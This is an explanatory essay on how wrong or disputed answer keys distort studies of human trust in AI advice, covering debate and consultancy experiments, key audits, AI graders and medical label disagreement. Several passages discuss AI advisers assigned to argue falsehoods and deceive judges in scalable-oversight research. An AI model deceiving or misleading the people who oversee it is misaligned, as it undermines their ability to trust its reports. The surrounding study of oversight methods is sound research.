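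In a debate about a story called *Rx*, the judge had to choose between "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown" as the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors. The first debater, assigned "Blood, Brain", began by admitting that neither answer was right, and quoted the passage that links the two services to medicine and surgery. They then argued that the writer might have been thinking of blood, because the Red Doctor handles blood tests, but gave less support for the brain. The second debater claimed that the doctors had no specialties and split the work equally, which the quoted passage contradicted. The judge was "deeply confused", chose "Unknown" with 60% confidence, and was marked correct.

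The judge thus sided with the less accurate adviser and was rewarded for an answer that the story contradicts. Trusting the debater who had reported the story correctly, and accepting their assigned answer of "Blood, Brain", would have counted as a mistake, although that answer was wrong too. The question had also passed the filter for unanimous validators, who may have picked "Unknown" because no other option was better.

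Feedback of this kind can make judges better at predicting the answer key without making them better at recognising a truthful adviser. Researchers could measure the two skills separately by asking judges both which answer is right and which one they expect to be marked correct.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions from the same reading test and AI models as the advisers. They kept only questions that every validator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous, and they gave the judges no feedback after an initial training phase. Human judges chose the keyed answer 88% of the time with debate and 78% with a consultant. Both figures are four points higher than in the earlier study, so the gap is still ten points.

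The advisers and judges were different, so the cleaner key may not be the reason for the higher scores. Pooled votes give better evidence that few of the keys were wrong. When Khan and colleagues combined several judges' votes on each question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose to between 95% and 98%. On a 47-question test, 98% means the pooled verdict differed from the key only once. The judges of these debates were also underconfident, whereas the earlier judges had looked overconfident at the top of the scale. A cleaner key would help produce that change, though this study also capped the confidence judges could report at 95%.

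An ambiguous question can do as much harm as a wrong key. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had AI models judge debates between other AI models. They examined 12 debates that the strongest judge got wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods. In 6 of the 12, the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the supposedly wrong answer won by reading the question in a way that supported that answer. Kenton and colleagues call these debaters dishonest, but some may have given a fair answer to one reasonable reading of the question.

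The same analysis covered 12 failures on ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles whose answers follow from stated rules. Eleven came from logical errors by the judge, one from poor debating, and none from ambiguity. Both samples are small and include only failures, so they don't show how often TruthfulQA's questions are ambiguous. But they suggest that the ambiguity comes from how people write questions and answers, because it didn't cause any of the failures when a formal system supplied both.

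### Assigning sides at random

Consultancy avoids much of the distortion in ordinary reliance studies because the researchers decide at random which side the adviser takes. Which half of the advice is wrong therefore doesn't depend on what the adviser knows or which misconceptions it shares with the key's writer. Only a share e of the advice that counts as wrong is actually right, as with the prepared advice in the LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues.

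The protection is somewhat weaker for apparent deceptions, where a judge accepts advice that is wrong according to the key. Judges accept right advice more often than wrong advice, so the share of these cases in which the advice was actually right is larger than e. In the study by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges sided with honest ones about 88% of the time. The next table applies these two rates to hypothetical key error rates. It assumes that one of the two options is right and that, when an AI chooses its own side, its errors are independent of the key's.

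| Who chooses the adviser's side | Keys that are wrong | "Wrong" advice that was right | Apparent deceptions in which the advice was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| An AI that is right 95% of the time | 3% | 37% | 56% |
| An AI that is right 95% of the time | 10% | 68% | 82% |

When 10% of answer keys are wrong and the AI's side is assigned at random, four in five apparent deceptions are real. If the AI chooses its own side, about four in five apparent deceptions are cases where a judge followed correct advice.

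Kenton and colleagues compared the two arrangements, again with AI judges. When the consultant could choose its side, it chose the key's answer on 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions with images. When it chose an answer the key marked wrong, judges were worse at rejecting its advice than when the researchers had assigned it a wrong answer. The researchers suggest this is because a model's own errors tend to be on harder questions.

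That explanation is plausible, but wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern. They are most common among the questions that a strong model appears to get wrong, and a judge is right to follow the model when its answer is actually correct. The tasks included GPQA and MMLU, which both have known faults, although Kenton and colleagues left out MMLU's business ethics questions for lacking clearly correct answers.

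Random assignment doesn't raise the accuracy ceiling, and it can't help when neither option is right, as in the debate about *Rx*. This can easily happen when researchers cut a four-option question down to two. They keep the keyed answer and one of the others, so if the key is wrong, the right answer may be one of the two they dropped. Both sides then argue for a wrong answer, and a judge who works out the right one gets no credit for it.

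A wrong key causes a further problem if the adviser is bad at lying. Judges of GPT-4 consultancies were right 87% of the time when the model argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that badly executed lies gave the model away. If the key is wrong, an AI told to defend the keyed answer is arguing for a falsehood. A judge who notices signs of a lie and rejects the answer is marked wrong, and the study records a failure to trust an honest adviser.

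### When an AI disagrees with the key

None of this justifies blaming the key for an AI's mistakes. The invented examples assume that the AI is right. In a real study, the AI may disagree with the key because the AI is wrong, and for a weak AI this is by far the more likely explanation. If an AI is right 60% of the time and 5% of keys are wrong, only about 7% of its disagreements with the key are due to an error in the key, by the formula from the section on reliance. Agreement among several AI models is weaker evidence of an error in the key than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes.

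A convincing explanation from the AI isn't strong evidence that its answer is right, either. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model with a good record persuaded 67% of participants to abandon a correct answer they had held with about 95% confidence. Experts are harder to mislead than undergraduates, but an expert who rejects the keyed answer after reading the AI's argument may have been misled too.

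Evidence that people can check for themselves is more useful. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were most accurate when debaters could present only quotations from the story. Adding arguments lowered accuracy because it helped the debater defending the wrong answer. The human judges saw both, and 81% of those who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

To show that a key is wrong, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on who presents it. For *Rx*, that evidence is the passage about medicine and surgery, which anyone can find in the story. For the ampoule question it would be the wording of the pharmacy standard, and for a mathematics problem it could be a proof that a computer has checked. A laboratory measurement could settle some chemistry questions. The evidence must also rule out the keyed answer, because a question may have two right answers and the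 AI may have given the other one.

Other evidence is weaker. If an expert reaches the AI's answer without having seen it, that supports the answer, unless both relied on the same mistaken source. If the question's writer admits an error, that carries some weight because writers have a reason to defend their work, but a writer can also give in to a confident argument. When the evidence for the AI's answer is no better than the evidence for the keyed one, researchers can't say whether a participant who followed the AI was too trusting or right.

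## How can a study find the wrong answers in its key?

Evidence that can settle an answer usually takes expert time, which is expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000 to build, not counting the salary of one of its authors. It paid its experts almost $100 an hour on average, and a rough budget for one question comes to two hours of paid work:

| Task | People | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
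| Write the question and its answer | 1 expert | 30 | 30 |
| Answer it without seeing the key | 2 experts | 15 | 30 |
| Try to answer it from outside the field | 3 non-experts | 20 | 60 |

This budget allows twice as much time for showing that non-experts fail a question as for checking whether its answer is right. In practice, the non-experts spent even longer, over 35 minutes on average, partly because they could earn large bonuses for correct answers.

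At these rates, one more expert could answer 300 questions blind in 75 hours, for about $7,500. If the questions were like FrontierMath's and took four hours each, the same check would cost $120,000. Researchers with a smaller budget have to choose which kind of check to pay for and which questions to check.

### What each method catches and misses

| Method | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
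| A second expert answers blind | The writer's slips and personal misunderstandings | Errors that both experts share |
| A reviewer reads the writer's reasoning, and the writer replies | Ambiguous wording, bad reasoning, the reviewer's own slips | Errors that the writer defends convincingly |
| Search of published research | Outdated facts, answers that contradict known results | Errors on points that nobody has published on, or that the literature shares |
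| AI flags questions for human review | Careless errors scattered through a large key | Wrong answers that the AI also gives |
| Computation or formal proof | Wrong results in questions with an exact meaning | Misreadings of the question, and most errors outside mathematics |

Experts should answer each question without seeing the key before they review the key's answer, because people who have seen a proposed answer tend to confirm it. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared how people label objects in photographs with and without a suggested label. In some image collections the suggestion clearly made people more likely to choose that label, while in another the effect was weak or absent. An expert who writes down an answer before seeing the key provides independent evidence about whether the key is right. If the two answers differ, discussion can then show whether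 the expert or the key's writer made a mistake, or whether they read the question differently.

Solving a question also exposes faults that reading it does not. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaned version of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read every problem statement twice, looking for missing information and other defects. Some ambiguities still went unnoticed until the team tried to solve the problems.

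Where a computer can test an answer, a few seconds of calculation may be more useful than another opinion. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reverses. But (9, 2) also works, because mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, which is five times 17. There are in fact infinitely many such pairs. The written solution finds the smallest pairs and treats them as the only ones. A reader could easily accept that mistake, but testing every pair of numbers up to 10 would have exposed it.

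One counterexample can refute an answer, but confirming an answer takes a proof. Even if a computer has checked the proof, reviewers still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question. Most hidden-answer studies in medicine, law or history can't check their keys this way.

### How many questions to check

If researchers can't check every item in a key, they can have a random sample audited. The auditors might, for example, examine 300 items and find fault with 15.4%, the rate the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam reported. The standard error is √(0.154 × 0.846 / 300), or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, so if the auditors examined the whole key, they would probably find fault with between 11.3% and 19.5% of it.

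The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes 1,200 items. Correcting a self-reliance score can require knowing the key's error rate to within a point or two. If the rate is near 10%, a margin of two points takes about 860 items and a margin of one point about 3,500. Many hidden-answer studies have a few hundred questions at most, so checking every question makes more sense for them than estimating a rate.

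None of this allows for mistakes by the auditors. If they catch a share s of the wrong keys and wrongly reject a share f of the sound ones, then

key error rate = (share rejected − f) / (s − f)

The next table applies this to the same 15.4%, with invented values for the auditors' reliability.

| Wrong keys caught | Sound keys wrongly rejected | Key error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 15.4% |
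| 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
| 60% | 10% | 10.8% |
| 60% | 1% | 24.4% |

The range across these plausible auditors is wider than the sampling margin. Adding questions doesn't narrow that range, so beyond a few hundred questions the money is often better spent on more thorough checks. Researchers can measure the auditors' reliability by mixing in questions with known answers, some deliberately keyed wrong. The auditors will probably do better on the planted errors than on real ones, because the experts who wrote the key missed the real ones.

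### Letting an AI choose what to recheck

AI models can answer every question in a key, so that people need to review only those where few or no models agree with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used this method on the multiple-choice questions in three exams. The researchers reviewed by hand every question on which at most one model matched the key. They found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam and none in the other two exams. This check would have missed any wrong key that two or more models matched.

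Researchers who have results from many models can check whether the models with high overall scores also do better on each question, as they should if the question is sound. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* flags questions where this relationship is weak or reversed, and questions whose results fit poorly with those on other questions. In the best case, experts confirmed a fault in 84% of the flagged questions. The method assumes that one underlying ability explains the scores, so it can also flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill. In a set of 997 school mathematics problems, 88 of which were known to be invalid, none of the method's checks found all 88.

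An audit can flag mostly faulty items and still miss many others. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 81% of flagged items proved to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. Suppose an audit with these rates flags 50 of 1,000 items. About 40 of the flagged items would be faulty, but so would about 29 of the 950 unflagged ones. After reviewers had dealt with every flagged item, more than 40% of the faulty items would remain.

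AI judges that examine the labels directly can miss even more. For ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, Guo estimates from one annotator's blind labels that 10% of the images have a wrong label. Two AI judges found wrong labels in only 4%.

Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they share errors. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries roughly as much independent evidence as

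n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced hardly any such cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) the correlation was 0.21, and ten judges were worth about 3.5. Choosing models from different families, changing the prompt or retraining with a different random seed did not remove the shared errors.

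A model can also match a wrong key because it learned the answer in training. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) cautions that audits based on disagreement underestimate severe label errors when the model has learned those labels. One Omni-MATH question makes such learning visible. It asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a particular 2023 contest, which nobody could work out without the contest papers. GPT-5 gave the keyed answer, 22. If that key had been wrong, the model's agreement would have made it look correct.

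### Rechecking only the disagreements

If experts recheck only the questions on which an AI and the key disagree, they miss the errors that the two share. The next table shows a hypothetical key to 1,000 questions, with 60 wrong answers. The AI gives the same wrong answer as the key on 20 of those 60 questions. It disagrees with the key on 100 questions in total, and experts recheck all 100 without making a mistake.

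| | Questions | Original score | Score after the recheck | Truly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key right, AI right | 880 | 880 | 880 | 880 |
| Key right, AI wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key wrong, AI right | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Key wrong, AI gives the same wrong answer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **900 (90%)** | **940 (94%)** | **920 (92%)** |

The original score was two points too low, and the corrected one is two points too high. The experts would also report that 4% of the keys were wrong, when 6% were.

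The remaining errors can distort comparisons between AIs even more. Suppose a second AI is also right on 920 questions, including the 20 whose keyed answers are still wrong. It would score 90% on the repaired key, four points behind the first AI, though the two are equally accurate. The gap would disappear if the study also rechecked the questions on which the second AI disagreed with the key.

Discrepancy analysis has the same weakness in medicine. Walter points out in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that doctors usually apply the definitive procedure only to people with at least one positive test result, so they learn little about the patients whom every test missed.

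Researchers can address this by also rechecking a random sample of the agreed questions. In the example, a sample of 300 of the 900 agreed questions would contain about seven wrong keys. Each sampled question represents three, so the researchers would estimate about 20 wrong keys among the agreed questions, with a 95% margin of error of about 12. They could then lower the AI's score by two points, plus or minus 1.2. With a sample of 100, they would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding no wrong keys.

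For a reliance study, rechecking the disagreements between the AI and the key is still the best place to start. Before the recheck, 40 of the 100 answers scored as AI errors were right, which would badly distort measured self-reliance. Afterwards, the remaining 60 are all real errors. The recheck misses the AI's other 20 mistakes, a quarter of its total, which the study still scores as good advice.

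Those 20 may be the most dangerous errors, because participants are also likely to fall for a mistake that both an expert and an AI made. Suppose participants accept 30% of the 60 visible errors and 80% of the 20 hidden ones. Their true over-reliance rate is 42.5%, but the study would report 30%.

### When the AI under study helps repair the key

The bias is hardest to avoid when researchers use an AI to find errors in the key and then score the same AI against the corrected key. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* describes such a repair. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 chose a dictionary sense for each of 4,917 words in context. If at least six chose a sense that differed from the existing label, the item went to three lexicographers, who each chose a sense without seeing the others' choices. The label was changed only if at least two of them chose the same new sense.

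The lexicographers reviewed the 363 selected items, which took 1,089 judgments instead of the 14,751 that a full review would have required. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that they couldn't answer or agree on. The 4,554 items not selected for review kept their old labels.

The lexicographers didn't know which sense the AI preferred or which one was the existing label, but the screen highlighted the senses that earlier annotators or the AI systems had considered plausible. Their instructions said a highlight was not a hint, but the highlights could still have influenced them. The paper also acknowledges that a label could change only where the GPT-5.5 panel had disputed it, which gives models of this kind an advantage.

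Scoring the same answers against the old and new labels gives an idea of how large that advantage was:

| Model | Old labels | New labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 95.6% | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 94.9% | 2.8 |

GPT-5.5 rose from last of the three to first. Most of its gain was probably legitimate, because the other two gained nearly as much without helping to choose the items, and Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection. GPT-5.5's lead is small enough to be chance, but it comes entirely from the 4,554 items that nobody reviewed because GPT-5.5's own variants had not disagreed strongly enough with their labels. On the 307 items that the lexicographers reviewed and kept, Claude Fable 5 was ahead by 68.1% to 66.1%. Reviewing a random sample of the unreviewed items would show whether GPT-5.5's lead is real.

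*WhoSaidIt* (2026), which tests whether models can infer a speaker's characteristics from text, reports a similar circularity. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find items with doubtful-looking labels, then included the same model in the evaluation. The annotators first labelled the items without seeing the model's answers, people made the final decisions under written guidelines, and the study also evaluated several other models on the same test. These precautions kept the AI from deciding the right answers, but its disagreements with the labels still affected which items people examined.

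A hidden-answer study can avoid most of the problem by using a different AI to flag questions, and preferably by also checking a random sample. If it has to use the adviser, it should report results under both the original and the repaired key, because a result that appears only under the repaired key may depend on which errors the adviser helped to find.

### Estimating error rates without a perfect key

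Researchers faced this problem long before language models. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, observed that computer diagnosis looks less accurate than it is when researchers take a physician's diagnosis as correct. Assuming that a senior clinician is always accurate doesn't solve the problem because, as Walter and Irwig note, it biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

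Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They developed it for patient records. For a set of questions answered by several experts, it works as follows, as the lecture notes *Annotator Reliability & Label Noise (II)* (2025) explain:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
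2. Compare each expert's answers with these guesses to estimate how often the expert makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right, giving more weight to the more reliable experts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The result can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with three annotators and two categories, A and B, where A is right for 20% of items. Two annotators choose A and the third chooses B. The first two often choose A by mistake, in 40% and 30% of the cases where B is right. When A is right, they choose it 75% and 65% of the time. The third annotator chooses B in 80% of the cases where B is right, and in only 10% of those where A is right. Multiplying the probabilities gives

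A: 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

B: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

B is about eight times as likely as A, so its probability is 89% even though it lost the vote.

The multiplication is valid only if the annotators err independently, meaning that for a given right answer, one person's mistake makes another person no more or less likely to make it too. Experts with the same training often violate this condition. Passonneau and Carpenter also point out that difficult items can produce shared errors, and recall a project in which annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-recognise names.

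In a hypothetical case, three experts answer two-option questions, and each option is correct on half of them. On 10% of the questions, all three give the same wrong answer because they learned the same outdated rule. On the rest, each expert errs independently 10% of the time, so each expert's true error rate is 19%.

A model that assumes independence would fit their answers perfectly and estimate each expert's error rate at about 9%. It would also estimate that the majority answer was wrong on about 2% of the questions, when the true figure is 12.5%. Adding more experts who had learned the same rule would only raise the probability the model assigns to the majority answer on those questions. The experts' answers alone could not reveal the mistake. Finding it would take either evidence from outside the panel or an expert with different training.

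Hui and Walter's method needs only two tests, applied to two populations. In an audit, the "disease" would be a wrong key, the tests could be a blind expert and a literature search, and the populations could be questions from two subjects. For each question, both checks flag the key, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of questions with these four outcomes add up to 100%, so each subject gives three independent numbers, six in all. There are also six unknowns: the share of wrong keys in each subject, and each check's rates of missed errors and false alarms.

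Six numbers can therefore determine six unknowns, provided that the two subjects have different shares of wrong keys. The checks must also be equally reliable in both subjects, which is doubtful if one subject is harder than the other. The checks' errors must again be independent of each other, given whether the key is right or wrong. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. A blind expert and a literature search are closer to having unrelated bases than two experts from the same department are, though an expert may have learned a mistake from the same papers that the search finds.

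Their own example used two skin tests for tuberculosis. The method estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In an earlier sanatorium study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The close match suggests that shared errors had little effect on the estimates, even though both tests worked on the skin. But the comparison wasn't fully independent, because the sanatorium study also supplied part of the data for the estimates, and it didn't check the tests' false alarms.

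Statisticians can relax the independence assumption if they have other information to replace it. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) simulated five medical tests, four of which shared errors, and found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates. Treating one imperfect test as perfect also caused substantial bias. The paper recommends models that allow for shared errors even when researchers aren't sure there are any, because the extra flexibility reduces precision only slightly. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that researchers still need information about which tests are likely to fail together. For an answer key, they would need to record where the experts trained and which sources they used.

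### Errors in the marking

A right answer can lose a mark even when the key is correct if the marker fails to see that the two match, as in the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem. Many evaluations use an AI grader for written answers, and its mistakes look just like errors in the key until a person reads the answers.

Ballon and colleagues studied both kinds of error in Omni-MATH. Their mathematician edited 647 of the 4,428 problem statements and flagged 247 as unsuitable for automatic grading. Some of the 247 depended on a picture or asked for a proof that the grader would compare with a one-line answer. The cleaning left 4,181 problems but did not cover their reference answers.

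Two AI graders, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, then marked five models' answers to these problems. The choice of grader changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro came third with 83.4% under Omni-Judge and first with 89.9% under GPT-5 mini, while Kimi K2 Thinking scored 87% under both. Marking errors therefore don't necessarily lower every model's score equally.

The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. They found that 11 had a wrong or incomplete reference answer and three had a badly posed problem. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent.

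For the problem about pairs of integers, one of the 14, GPT-5 described the full infinite family of solutions. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it was instructed to treat the reference answer as correct. Omni-Judge accepted it, but only because it wrongly judged the answer equivalent to the four pairs listed in the key. A better grader makes fewer marking errors, but it also applies a wrong key more consistently.

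The mathematicians checked only cases where the graders disagreed, so the 11 faulty reference answers they found do not mean that 11% of the key is wrong. Scaled up to all 338 disagreements, they suggest about 37 faulty answers, or just under 1% of the 4,181. That figure is closer to a minimum because, judging by the published scores, both graders rejected about 500 of GPT-5's answers, and nobody checked how many of those were right.

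Some evaluations have no answer key and let an AI judge decide which answers are correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that such judges consistently overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept any mistake they would have made too. The judge's own answers in effect serve as the key, so they need the same checks as an expert's.

A grader can also mark an AI wrong for correctly saying that a question is faulty. Omni-MATH has 61 problems that originally came with a picture, and for 28 of them GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information. The mathematicians confirmed that the necessary information was missing, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. In a hidden-answer study marked this way, participants who agreed with the AI that the question had no answer would count as over-relying on it.

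## What should a study do with answers that experts still dispute?

Discussion settles most disagreements between experts. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, panels of radiologists resolved 88% of their disagreements about X-rays within two rounds of discussion. Some discussions about nodules still ended in a hedged answer. When competent experts have heard each other's reasons and still differ, another round of checking is unlikely to settle the answer, so researchers have to decide whether and how to score the item.

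### How often doctors disagree

Much of the evidence comes from medicine. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians judged whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. OpenAI reported lower agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives passes and failures equal weight, although 77% of cases passed.

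The physicians worked alone, so discussion might have resolved many of these disagreements. If it resolved 88% of them, as it did for the radiologists, fewer than 3% of cases would remain in dispute.

The split rate also doesn't measure how evenly physicians are divided, because 94% of the cases had only two graders. Two graders would split on 22.5% of cases if 13% of physicians dissented on every case. They would split just as often if physicians were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest, which would be a far more serious problem for an answer key.

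Faulty questions explain some of the disagreement among graders. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where other physicians had tagged the question as ambiguous or lacking context. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Medical uncertainty probably made little difference because physicians can agree on how to answer an uncertain question, for example by admitting the uncertainty.

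Before treating an item as disputed, researchers should add any missing details and ask the experts again. If the experts then agree that the evidence doesn't settle the question, the answer key can list "unsettled" as the correct answer. Better wording won't remove most disagreement, though, since the tags explain only about 3% of its variation.

Experts can also disagree because their field accepts several standards. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing managers at a US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools for radiology. The developers had reported high accuracy, but all five tools disappointed the managers in local trials, which mostly used the judgments of the hospital's own radiologists as the answer key.

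One tool estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Physicians do this by finding the closest match in an atlas of X-rays, and they don't all use the same atlas. A tool trained on one atlas can differ from a radiologist who uses another without either being wrong. Naming the atlas in the question might settle such an item. In other cases the managers had no standard to name. "There's no gold standard," one said, adding that nobody knew whether the radiologist was right.

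### Is disagreement information or error?

Some researchers see expert disagreement as information that is lost when an answer key lists only one answer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that correctness in medicine is plural, and that a system is right only if it is appropriately uncertain about ambiguous cases.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that supports this view. Six dermatologists looked at photographs of one skin lesion and ranked the possible diagnoses. Five listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and four listed hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. A common way to combine such lists gives a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third. If tied diagnoses each get the full points for their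 place, hemangioma ranks first, with 3.5 points to melanoma's 3.33.

A key that listed only "hemangioma" would hide how close the decision was. It would also give full credit to one of the two AI models in the example, which included hemangioma in its top three but left out melanoma. Yet the dermatologists' lists still show what a doctor should do. Melanoma is a serious possibility, so the patient needs further examination whichever diagnosis is right.

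Some disagreement, however, is simply error. *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria of a related test, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. The guidelines contradicted 28 criteria and reported a lack of consensus or evidence on only 9. An AI model made most of these comparisons, and guidelines can be out of date, but the counts suggest that conflicts with established advice are at least as common as open medical questions.

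Doctors also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, agreement between pathologists on such cases was 48%. The two studies may not define agreement in the same way, but the figures are close enough to suggest that much of this disagreement is inconsistency rather than differing views. Researchers can test for this by asking each expert to answer the disputed items again some weeks later. An expert who changes an answer without new evidence gives little support to either answer.

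### Dropping disputed items

Many researchers remove disputed items. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* describes a test whose makers dropped 176 of 588 items because fewer than 70% of the panel favoured the same side of the scale. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, which evaluates an AI system on cancer patients' records, left out questions that both annotators had declined to answer.

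A good statistical reason to drop disputed items is that they can make a real difference between groups harder to detect. Suppose that 20% of a study's items are disputed and that their keyed answers are no better than coin flips. A true 10-point gap between two groups on the other items then shrinks to 8 points overall. Dropping the disputed items restores the full gap. It also leaves fewer items, but a study that kept the disputed ones would have to start with 25% more items to detect the gap equally reliably.

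The drawback is that the study becomes easier. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, and took the majority label as the key. They scored three other radiologists and several AI models against it. The table shows how often each matched the key on whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a pacemaker.

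| How the five radiologists split | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| **All** | **500** | **93%** | **72%** | **72%** |

Keeping only the X-rays on which the panel was unanimous would raise the radiologists' score to 98% and widen their lead over the AI models from 21 points to 26. On the X-rays that split the panel 3–2, the lead is 5 to 7 points.

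Skin diagnosis shows a similar pattern. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) counts an answer as correct if the right condition is among the first three named. In one of two sets of cases, dermatologists scored 91.5% and an AI scored 81.6% when a panel of three was unanimous. The scores were equal when two of the three agreed. When all three differed, the AI scored 63.0% and the dermatologists 61.6%, a gap small enough to be chance.

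This doesn't show that the AI matches dermatologists on hard cases. Elangovan and colleagues point out that when the key is close to arbitrary, strong and weak answerers get similar scores. But a study that used only unanimous cases would have no evidence about the cases where a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion. In the hospital study, the managers continued with three of the five tools. They chose two of these, for bone age and brain tumours, partly because the field had no established standard for the task. A reliance study that dropped disputed cases would leave out much of what the hospital wanted those two tools for.

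### Keeping the majority answer

A majority answer lets researchers keep every item and is more stable than one expert's opinion. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) found that the combined votes of three dermatologists were more reproducible than individual opinions, with agreement scores of 0.73 and 0.62 respectively.

But more reproducible answers can still be in dispute. In the skin images that Stutz and colleagues examined, the top diagnosis was uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. An AI's measured accuracy varied by up to four points, depending on which plausible reading of the doctors' opinions served as the key. Asking another expert to break ties doesn't remove the uncertainty. Elangovan and colleagues treat the tie-breaker's answer as one more opinion, since a different expert might have chosen the other answer.

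A majority key also unfairly favours the experts who voted on it. Suppose three experts answer two-option questions, and each is independently right 70% of the time. Each expert matches the majority 79% of the time, because their own vote counts towards it. An equally accurate outsider or AI matches it only 61% of the time. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) avoids this by holding out each of three dermatologists in turn and comparing both that dermatologist and the AI with the other two.

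### Scoring against the spread of expert answers

Medical educators give partial credit for minority answers in the *script concordance test*. Examinees read about a patient and judge, on a scale from −2 to +2, how a new fact affects a proposed diagnosis or treatment. A panel of physicians independently answers the same questions. The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

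*Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing such tests, gives an example in which 15 panel members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. Each answer's score is the number of members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer, so these three earn 1, 0.13 and 0.07 points, and the two answers nobody chose earn nothing. If a panel split 10 to 8, the minority answer would earn 0.8. An examinee therefore loses much less by siding with a large minority than by choosing an answer that almost no expert supports.

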